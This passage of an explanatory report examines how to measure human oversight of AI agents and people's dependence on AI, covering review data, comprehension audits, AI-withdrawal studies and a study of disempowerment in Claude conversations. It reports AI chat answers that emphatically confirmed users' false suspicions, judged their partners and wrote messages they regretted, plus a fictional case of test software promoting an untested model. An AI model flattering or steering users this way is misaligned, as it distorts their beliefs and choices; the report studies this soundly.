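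Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents spent about 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to respond. This wait could be a sign of control, since the agents stop until someone answers, but it doesn't show how much thought the person gave the answer. The wait also gives the company a reason to want faster answers. Hochstein quotes an engineer who complained that agents ask for trivial help as urgently as they report serious problems. The share of interactive sessions that employees devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Some of that work is oversight, but it also includes writing instructions for groups of agents and building agents to sort other agents' requests.

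According to PyTorchKR, Anthropic deleted or reversed code written by agents at the same rate as code written by people. This is reassuring about quality if people would have noticed the faults. But each engineer was adding about five times as many changes as in December 2025, so at a constant rate of faults there would be about five times as many bad changes to find.

Anthropic has also studied Claude Code use outside the company, covering about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The study was partly meant to learn whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. Someone directing an agent may decide what to build but leave the agent to decide how. For example, a shop owner might ask for a booking page and let Claude choose how to store customers' details. The owner can see whether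 the page takes bookings but may not know that the storage is insecure, and so may never overrule Claude on it. Session data can show who made each choice, but not whether the person understood the choices they left to Claude. The study also averaged 1.7 sessions per person, so it can't follow many individuals for long enough to see whether they make fewer decisions over time.

### Human review in open-source projects

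In open-source projects, anyone can see who reviewed a change to the code and what they wrote. Bodkin and colleagues analysed 2,135 repositories (collections of code) from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. The unit of analysis is the pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can review before it is merged.

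| Merged pull requests | Reviewed by another person, early 2024 | Reviewed by another person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77–78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Detected AI use | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

Most pull requests still get a human review, but reviewers write far fewer comments per line, which Bodkin and colleagues take as a sign of reduced attention. Comments fell by more than half even where the researchers detected no AI use, so AI authorship can't fully explain the drop unless much of it went undetected. Much of it may have, because their method detects only AI tools that leave a trace. It found them in 17% of pull requests by the second quarter of 2026.

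Much of the fall in comments per line comes from longer pull requests. The study's monthly totals imply that the average reviewed pull request with no detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments on each one fell by roughly a quarter, from about 1.4 to 1.1. Comments per line fell by 54%. Pull requests with detected AI use also received about 1.1 comments each in June 2026. The line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody would be expected to comment on, so the per-line figure may exaggerate the loss of attention, although comments per pull request also fell.

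The evidence for the steep fall in review of high-volume accounts is weaker. Bodkin and colleagues put an account in this group if it merged at least 300 pull requests in any quarter, whether or not it used AI. In the 332 repositories that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' pull requests in June 2026, so most of the drop to 20% came from changes in which projects were in the data. But the fall in comments per line on other pull requests was nearly as large in those 332 repositories as in the full data.

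A drop in review comments is ambiguous, like a drop in overrides. The code may have improved, or an AI reviewer may have raised the obvious points first, and the study doesn't count AI reviews as human reviews. Private company code may also get more or less scrutiny than public code.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues object that a company can't tell from metrics like these when to stop. They propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of work to check whether they understand it.

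The auditors choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, so the team doesn't have time to learn what it should already know. For up to about 90 minutes, team members explain how the work is designed, how it behaves, why they made particular choices and what they found. They may use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. At least one team member must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. Team members don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably.

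If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team shows that it understands the work. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's authority to release anything. The team can appeal, and nobody should face discipline for a poor result.

In a fictional case that Bodkin and colleagues generated with Claude and then edited, a team's software tests versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. When an auditor asks what happens if a test stops early, the team leader answers that the software leaves that version out of the ranking. In fact, it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed tests, so a version could be promoted without finishing its tests. The team fails the audit, although people reviewed every pull request and the review records looked good. In a second case, an engineer can't explain an odd result but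 knows what might have caused it and admits not having investigated. That team passes because the audit tests understanding, not the quality of the science.

The number of audits a company needs depends on how common failures are. If a fraction f of contributions would fail and auditors choose n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but with a rate of 5%, the same chance takes 90 audits. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only half, a company with a 25% failure rate would need 35 audits instead of 17. Finding one failure is also not enough to estimate the failure rate precisely, since one failure in 17 audits is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 27%.

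No AI company has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits, which would take two auditors about three months and require roughly 1,000 hours from the auditors and 150 from the company. They acknowledge that auditors who depend on a company for access or income may hesitate to fail it, and that a pilot that found no gaps could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits missed the gaps. The audits also test only whether staff understand their work, which is half of what Chan and colleagues mean by oversight. An engineer may understand a system and still approve it against their own judgment because a release is due. Planted errors and override records provide better evidence of whether people act on what they know.

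### Using AI to review AI

This could all be too pessimistic if AI makes people better at oversight. Chan and colleagues list several ways it might. Agents can do routine work, which leaves people more time for review. They also leave detailed logs, and companies can monitor them continuously, which employees wouldn't accept for themselves. AI tools may find errors that people miss, and more capable systems may make fewer errors. Programmers long ago stopped reading the machine code their software compiles to, and they can build more complicated programs as a result.

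The comparison with machine code is only partly convincing. Compilers, which translate software into machine code, follow fixed rules and rarely make mistakes, whereas an AI agent interprets a request and can misunderstand it. People may also use the time they save to produce more instead of checking more. These are reasons to doubt AI-assisted review, but they don't show that it fails. Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review as an addition to human understanding, but reject it as a replacement until someone proves that it is adequate. Unaided human review hasn't been proven adequate either, and it may not be practical at a company that produces millions of words a week per engineer.

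An office can plant errors in reports to test whether officers still search them or check only what an AI reviewer flags. Suppose it plants 100 errors. Officers working alone catch 70, and the AI working alone catches 90. If the officers accept every correct warning from the AI and still search the rest of each report as well as before, they might catch seven of the ten errors it missed, for a total of 97. If they check only what the AI flags, the total is 90.

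Both arrangements catch more errors than the officers' original 70, so AI assistance can raise the total caught even when people become less attentive. The office should therefore report both the total catch rate and the share of the AI's misses that people catch. That share falls from 70% to zero if officers stop searching for themselves, and the total alone could hide the drop. The share may also be low because errors an AI misses tend to be hard for people too. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the AI that wrote the report may share its blind spots, which would make people's own search more valuable.

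Errors of policy need to be counted separately from other errors. An AI reviewer that judges drafts by past decisions would approve the report refusing flats near the station, so the office could have a high overall catch rate while nobody enforced the council's new policy.

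## Measuring dependence by taking the AI away

Officers who stop checking AI drafts for errors may eventually lose the ability to write reports themselves. Usage records collected while the AI is available don't show this kind of dependence, so the most direct way to measure it is to take the AI away and see how well people work without it.

### Gain, drop and loss

Suppose an officer's reports average 80 out of 100 before the office adopts AI. A year later, they average 92 with AI but only 70 without it.

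| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from AI | 92 − 80 | 12 |
| Drop when the AI is withdrawn | 92 − 70 | 22 |
| Loss of unaided ability since before adoption | 80 − 70 | 10 |

The drop in score when the AI is taken away equals the gain from using it plus the loss of unaided skill. If the office only took the AI away, it would measure a drop of 22 but not know how much of that was lost skill. An officer who had always scored 70 unaided would show the same drop with no loss. To separate the loss from the gain, the office needs an unaided score from before it adopted AI.

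It also needs a comparison group. The ten-point loss could have another cause, such as harder applications, or it could be an underestimate. If officers who never used AI improved from 80 to 84 over the same year, the AI user has fallen 14 points behind where they might have been. A recruit who learned the job with AI has no earlier score, so the only way to estimate what they failed to learn is to compare them with recruits who trained without it.

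### The Dependency Ratio

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a different calculation. Their Dependency Ratio divides the AI's score when it works alone by the score of a person working with it, and their Human Reliance Index is what remains:

D = AI alone / person with AI

HRI = 1 − D

In their example, an engineer looks for the cause of a fault. The engineer alone is right 70% of the time, the AI alone is right 80% of the time, and the two together are right 92% of the time. D is 0.80/0.92, or 0.87, and the HRI is 0.13. They class a D from 0.8 to 1 as dominated by AI, though they call the thresholds heuristic.

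Neither number uses the engineer's unaided score. If the engineer could diagnose only 10% of faults alone, D would still be 0.87, even though losing the AI would be a disaster. The ratio is useful for showing how little a person adds to the AI, but it doesn't measure dependence. The framework's fourth metric, the yearly change in unaided performance in periodic "AI-off" tests, comes closer. For the officer above, it would be −10 points.

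All the results come from a simulation of 1,000 artificial agents. Di Santi and Florida assumed that agents learn about a fiftieth as fast with AI as without it, and that relying on AI wears skills away, so the simulation can't show whether either happens to people. They say it doesn't estimate human deskilling. Agents that always delegated ended with almost no skill of their own, yet their skill was barely changing in the final measurement period, presumably because they had so little left to lose. An organisation that adopts the metric late could also see little change, and would need an early score to recognise that skill had already been lost.

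### Outages

An unexpected outage takes an AI service away from many people at once, including those who would not have volunteered for an experiment. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied eight major ChatGPT outages during US stock market hours between February and August 2023, which lasted about two hours on average. Trading volume fell, but only after about 30 minutes, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The fall was larger for companies that had just published news.

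Its size is less clear, because two articles from the researchers' own university disagree. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* puts it at roughly 10% of average volume, and Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* puts it at roughly 6%.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) measured individual investors' trading during 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024, comparing each five-minute interval with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Their trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%.

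These are good tests of whether people were using ChatGPT, but a drop in trading doesn't show that they traded worse without it. In He's study, prices were about 9% less volatile during outages, and trading became slightly cheaper. Investors' opinions also differed more, which He interprets as a sign that ChatGPT normally pushes them towards the same view. But Cheng and colleagues found that AI-assisted trading helps share prices reflect companies' true prospects in the long run. It is still unclear whether investors were worse off without ChatGPT.

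Researchers now have many more outages to work with. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that the network-testing company Ookla counted 51 days of major disruption across four AI apps in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. Claude accounted for 39 of them. But if unusually high demand causes outages, they will cluster on busy days, and a simple comparison with quieter days will mismeasure dependence on AI.

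### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in 2023, after the country's data protection authority acted against it. Economists could compare Italians with people in countries that kept access. For example, if output fell by 3% among Italian programmers and rose by 3% among French programmers, they would estimate the ban's effect at about −6%. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban.

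Studies of the same ban reached different conclusions. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, published about 50% fewer software releases in the first two business days of the ban and then quickly recovered. Their later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), compared the four days before the ban with the first four days of it. It found no significant overall effect, but less experienced programmers produced more and better work without ChatGPT.

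In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. They measured productivity by counting new projects and code contributions, and found that losing ChatGPT reduced it by 6.4%. It also reduced the use of programming languages new to the user by 8.4%. Less experienced programmers lost the most productivity, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

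Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short, because software takes weeks to design, write and test. That plausibly explains the missing overall effect, but not why beginners would do better at first. Both teams also counted activity, which can rise when people struggle. For example, someone who takes three attempts to fix their own mistake contributes code three times.

The averages include people who never used ChatGPT. If only a quarter of the Italian programmers did, and the ban affected nobody else, an average fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of about 26% among users. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) comes closer to measuring the effect on users. It applied AI-text detectors to the reports of financial analysts and confirmed that Italian analysts used AI less during the ban. They issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same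 companies, and the forecasts became less accurate. The effect was stronger among analysts whose earlier reports had looked more like AI writing.

ChatGPT had been out for only about four months when the ban began, so few people could have lost a skill to it. The drop these studies measured was therefore mostly the loss of the gain AI had given people. Their figures are also a poor guide to 2026, when many programmers hand whole tasks to AI.

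### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

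This measures a loss, and the outcome matters to patients. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI and had no comparison group, so the patients or the season might account for some of the difference.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. The trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, with the three quantities in percentage points.

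| Doctors | Before | With AI | After | Gain | Drop | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 7.6 | 3.2 | −4.4 |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | −1.6 | −0.5 | 1.1 |

After adjusting for differences between patients, such as age and symptoms, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in unaided detection for either group of doctors. The only significant effect was the inexperienced doctors' gain while they had AI. These doctors also seem to have improved without AI, but their last group of patients was older and had more symptoms.

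Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped completely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss might be temporary. It may also matter that AI didn't help the experienced Norwegians, so they had little reason to rely on it.

The Norwegian trial could have missed a modest loss. If each colonoscopy is treated as independent, the 95% interval for the experienced doctors runs from a 4.9-point fall to a 2.7-point rise. A fall as large as the Polish one looks unlikely, but a four-point fall remains plausible. The trial planned for 688 colonoscopies per group in each phase, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change. By the standard formula, 688 colonoscopies give only about a 50% chance, and an 80% chance would require nearly 1,400.

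Training with AI may even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists trained with AI did better in their later independent colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. But the study had only six endoscopists, so one or two talented people could have produced that result.

### Skills that people never learn

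The office's new recruits have only ever corrected drafts, so they have no old skill to lose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from an Anthropic research programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI affects people who are still learning a skill. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

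The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower out of 27 and didn't finish significantly faster. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot.

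| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
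| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI, so the programmers who scored better may simply have been more curious. The trial shows that people using AI learned less about one library in about half an hour, based on a quiz they took straight afterwards. It doesn't prove that AI makes people slower and dumber, as some readers concluded, and Goedecke questions that reading in *How does AI impact skill formation?* Nobody tested whether the gap would close after a month of using Trio at work.

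In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran larger trials in which they withdrew the AI without warning. In the first, 305 people worked through 12 fraction problems, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then everyone did three more unaided. Those who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped nearly twice as many.

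That comparison was flawed because the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could copy the answers and stay in. In a second trial with 585 people, they based exclusions on an unaided pretest. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six, with 71% for people who had been given AI and 77% for those who had not, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. People who said they mainly asked the AI for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who asked for hints did about as well as people who never had AI.

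Fifteen minutes is too short for people to lose something they learned at school. The participants more likely missed some practice, or lost interest in doing work the AI had just been doing for them. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, so they also had little reason to persist.

To measure dependence over longer periods, researchers can use tests that already ban AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Those whose practice showed more signs of AI use improved more slowly, except those on the rosters of elite contests that forbid AI. Selection for these contests may favour people who use AI to learn rather than to avoid learning. Universities can similarly use supervised exams, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) warns against simply subtracting exam marks from coursework marks. Exams also differ from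 coursework in format, timing and stakes, so the gap isn't a measure of dependence on AI.

### What a withdrawal test can miss

A two-hour outage might not disrupt the planning office's work, because officers can return phone calls and write their reports in the afternoon. Even a month without AI wouldn't reveal the full extent of the office's dependence. If the local university has closed its planning course and the officers who used to train recruits have retired, the office could struggle for years because it could neither hire trained planners nor train new ones. Short tests can also overstate dependence, because people who have lost a skill may regain it with practice. Recording how fast performance recovers would help correct for this, and would supply some of the evidence on reversibility that RAND has called for.

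People may also switch to another AI. Lee reports that one of the stock market researchers, Cheng Qiang, thinks fears of a market shutdown from a single outage are "unwarranted because competing tools are available." He points out that switching would make the outage studies understate the effect of AI as a whole. If 40% of users switched to an equally good tool, a measured fall of 6% would mean a 10% fall with no AI at all. Some Italians got around the ban with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, but Bonabi and colleagues tested for such workarounds and concluded that they made little difference. LeCompte reports in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* that a March 2026 study by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic used outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Simultaneous outages at several services would be the most informative, but they are probably rare.

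A more basic objection is that losing a skill may not matter if the tool is always there. Few people regret being unable to do long division quickly. In the example of the officer, if AI is unavailable for a fraction u of the time, the average score is

92 − 22u

This stays above the old score of 80 until u exceeds 12/22, so the officer does better with AI unless the AI is unavailable more than about 55% of the time. The objection is sound for ordinary work with a reliable tool.

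It is weaker when a single failure does great harm, as when a doctor misses a cancer, because then the average isn't what counts. It also fails when people need the skill to check the AI's work, and the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial fell furthest behind at finding errors. Finally, losing a skill weakens the office's position with its supplier. Cancelling the contract would lose the office 12 points at first but 22 a year later, so the supplier can then raise the price or change how the tool behaves with less risk of losing the customer.

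### A planned day without AI

An organisation can measure dependence without waiting for an outage by asking people to stop using AI. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea to work for four days without AI chatbots and to write a diary entry whenever they wanted to use one. Participants put tasks off until the study was over, dropped some altogether, and accepted lower standards. One stopped polishing the English in emails to a professor. Oh and colleagues interpret this behaviour as a sign that people had reorganised their work around AI, rather than lost skills. However, all ten participants said that AI had held back their learning.

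One participant said they wouldn't have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week. If staff could choose the day, the test would therefore miss the work they most need AI for. The planning office should pick the days at random and, as with planted errors, tell staff that tests will happen but not when. It should leave out urgent cases and let a manager end the test if someone could come to harm.

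The office also has to make sure that staff are working without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after explicit warnings. In later rounds, the researchers confirmed compliance by recording participants' screens. An office could block AI services on its network and ask staff to report, without penalty, when they used AI on their phones.

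A single day produces little data because the office writes only about five reports a day. If scores have a standard deviation of ten points, the office needs about 16 unaided reports in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point loss between rounds. Detecting a five-point loss takes 63. The office could have each of its ten officers write reports on two old applications, which would give 20 reports in a day and put no real applicant at risk. Graders shouldn't know which reports involved AI. Half the officers could use the AI on the first day and work without it on the next, while the other half do the reverse, so that the office compares the same people on the same kinds of application.

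The scores show how much performance drops without the AI, and repeating the test every few months shows any further loss. The office should also record several other things.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Time spent on each task | Quality may hold up only because people work more slowly |
| Tasks that people postponed, dropped or did to a lower standard | Scores cover only finished work |
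| Help from colleagues and use of other tools | People may replace the AI instead of managing without it |
| Backlog and overtime in the following week | Some of the cost arrives later |
| Tasks that nobody could do, and the reason | The obstacle may be a missing document or a retired expert, not a missing skill |
| Whether recommendations follow current council policy | Officers may do better on this without the AI |

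Officers could do better on the last item without the AI. If the AI still follows the council's old policy, an officer working alone might take longer and write a clumsier report, but one that recommends what the council now wants.

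## Measuring loss of judgment in individual conversations

People also bring AI questions about their own lives, such as whether to leave a partner or how to answer an angry relative. Productivity scores and override rates don't show whether people still make up their own minds about these questions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost judgment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

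### Beliefs, value judgments and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. The definition takes a person's circumstances as given, so a prisoner who understands their situation and acts on their own values within it can be less disempowered than a millionaire who does neither.

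The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could distort the decision in three ways:

- **Reality distortion:** the AI leads the person to believe that the land is degraded scrub, when it is a forest with endangered species.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the person knows the facts, but the AI pressures them, without their noticing, into putting economic needs above the environment.
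- **Action distortion:** the person wants to protect the forest but is short of time, so they have the AI write their public comment, and the comment misstates their position.

An AI that pushed a supporter of the development towards protecting the forest would be just as disempowering.

The researchers also looked for four amplifying factors, which they expected to make disempowerment more likely.

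| Factor | Meaning | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Authority projection | The user treats the AI's judgment as superior to their own | The user submits to the AI completely |
| Attachment | The user forms a strong emotional bond with the AI | The user no longer knows who they are without it |
| Reliance and dependency | The user needs the AI to cope with daily life | The user can't get through a day without it |
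| Vulnerability | The user is in distress or has little support | The user is in an acute crisis |

None of these counts as disempowerment by itself. Most people treat their doctor as an authority, usually with good reason.

Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowerment only if people need that skill to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. A sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go with GPS, so that loss wouldn't necessarily count. Similarly, a planning officer who writes worse reports without AI isn't necessarily disempowered, but one who can no longer tell whether a report is true may be.

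### Potential and outcome

Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values or what they did after the chat. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measure disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation is the kind that could distort someone's beliefs, judgments or actions. They compare this with a visit to a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes how patients understand their health. The potential for disempowerment is always present, but it does no harm if the doctor acts in the patient's interest.

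Counting conversations with high potential therefore measures how often risky situations occur. Some users in those conversations will have ignored the AI, and some will have received good advice that they would endorse years later.

### Rating the conversations

The sample contained 1,499,397 consumer conversations from Claude.ai, dated December 12–19, 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample.

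The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for every form of distortion and every amplifying factor. For action distortion, asking "should I send this now?" is mild, and handing over many decisions in different areas of life is severe. If the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, the model also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. Finally, the model described what happened in each conversation, and the researchers used Clio to group and summarise the descriptions.

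To check Opus's ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus matched 74% of them exactly and was within one level on 96%. Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "moderate" would fail only when the correct rating was "none".

The check is also too small for events this rare. Opus found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1,140, which is roughly 1% of those that passed the screening. If it wrongly rated 1% of the conversations that passed as severe, those mistakes would produce about 1,100 cases. Even if Opus made no mistakes on 50 conversations, its error rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%. The study probably missed some cases too, because in a separate test the screening step removed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.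 Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

Opus wrongly flagged some conversations as authority projection. In these, the user claimed authority over the AI and demanded that it call them "Master". They were the second most common type of flagged conversation, after those in which users treated the AI as an expert or mentor.

### How often it happened

Anthropic's summary of the study gives approximate rates for each level.

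| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
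| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Results varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one form of distortion, according to the paper, though a chart in Anthropic's summary shows a figure closer to 9.5%. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of conversations. The average over all conversations can therefore fall simply because programmers use Claude more. The potential for distortion also rose with the severity of each amplifying factor, but the same model rated both, so some of that link could come from how it rates emotional conversations.

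In the most common pattern of reality distortion, a user voiced a suspicion or a grand belief about themselves, the AI agreed emphatically, and the user built on that agreement. The AI rarely invented claims outright. In value judgment distortion, users asked who was in the wrong and the AI told them, for instance by calling a partner "toxic". In action distortion, the AI wrote complete messages for users to send, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait. Users usually asked for these responses and seldom objected to them.

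Signs of actual distortion were rarer. Opus detected actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and actual action distortion in 0.018% (about 270). Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs the AI had confirmed. Others had sent messages the AI had written and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no actual value judgment distortion, but it would be hard to spot because someone who has adopted another's values may feel no regret.

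Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a likely lower bound, because most people who regret following an AI's advice won't return to the same chat and say so. This is reasonable if the rating raises few false alarms, but they had checked this part of it against only a handful of real examples.

Small rates can still mean large numbers. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% gives

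100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000

conversations a day with severe reality distortion potential. At 1 in 300, more than 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. The calculation assumes that other chatbots and their users resemble Claude's, and it scales up any rating errors along with the real cases.

### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps longer. They sampled 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The amplifying factors, especially vulnerability, also became more common. All the combined rates stayed below 10%.

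The cause is unknown. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about the time of the sharp rise, but the increase was spread over several months. Sensitive topics made up a growing share of the rated conversations, but potential also increased within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started using it or rating it.

Better models may also have given people fewer failures to complain about, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those rated, but this effect alone looks too small to explain a sharp rise. Thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% of the total in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. If the number of thumbs up had stayed the same and only complaints had fallen, every 1,000 ratings at the start would have become about 904 at the end. Any kind of conversation rated as often as before would then have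 grown as a share of the total by only about a tenth.

### Why approval is a poor guide

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three forms of distortion. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A company that relied on satisfaction scores would therefore miss reality distortion, and might mistake it for good service.

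Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The ratings therefore don't prove that people prefer to be disempowered.

The finding matters because developers often train AI with preference models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test conversations with Claude's help, generated 32 answers to each, and picked the ones that a standard preference model scored highest. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so the preference model neither strongly favored nor discouraged them.

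The difference between a disempowering answer and an acceptable one can be small. When a parent asked what to do about a three-year-old's tantrum over the television, two test answers advised keeping it off. The grading model labeled one disempowering because it gave direct orders, and the other acceptable because it added that the parent knew their child best. That phrase may help some parents think for themselves, but an AI could learn to add it to every answer without changing its influence.

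### Questionnaires about dependence

Psychologists have studied the same problem by asking people about themselves. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) reviews several questionnaires, including these four.

| Questionnaire | Items | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11 | Symptoms adapted from psychiatric criteria for addiction |
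| Generative AI Dependency Scale | 11 | Preoccupation with AI, negative consequences and withdrawal |
| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale | 8 | Dependence on chatbots for information and tasks, as a single score |
| LLM-D12 | 12 | Dependence for tasks and decisions, and dependence for companionship, scored separately |

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Dependency* (Goh, Hartanto and Majeed, 2025) introduces the Generative AI Dependency Scale and reports six studies of it with 1,333 people in the United States and Singapore. People who took it twice got similar scores (retest reliability was 0.87 out of 1). People with higher scores tended to be lonelier, procrastinate more and think less critically. These correlations don't show that dependence caused any of these problems, since lonely people, for example, may turn to AI more.

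A consistent score can still measure the wrong thing. *Generative AI dependency and perceived learning outcomes among university students* quotes one statement from the scale: "My decisions are often influenced by generative AI." Someone who regularly asks AI for a second opinion and weighs it carefully would agree, and so would someone who does whatever the AI says. Tran and colleagues object that most of these questionnaires mix different kinds of reliance, so a person who uses AI to work faster and a person who uses it to cope with loneliness can get the same score. The LLM-D12 avoids this by measuring these two kinds of reliance separately.

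In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) studied 290 Americans aged 18–25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 agreed they were dependent on AI but didn't score as dependent on existing measures. Participants described dependence in terms of constant use, saving effort and handing tasks over. The measures may be missing a real kind of dependence, or young people may use the word loosely.

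These scores also can't show how many people are dependent. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* notes that the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale, for example, has no clinical cut-off. Any threshold would therefore be arbitrary.

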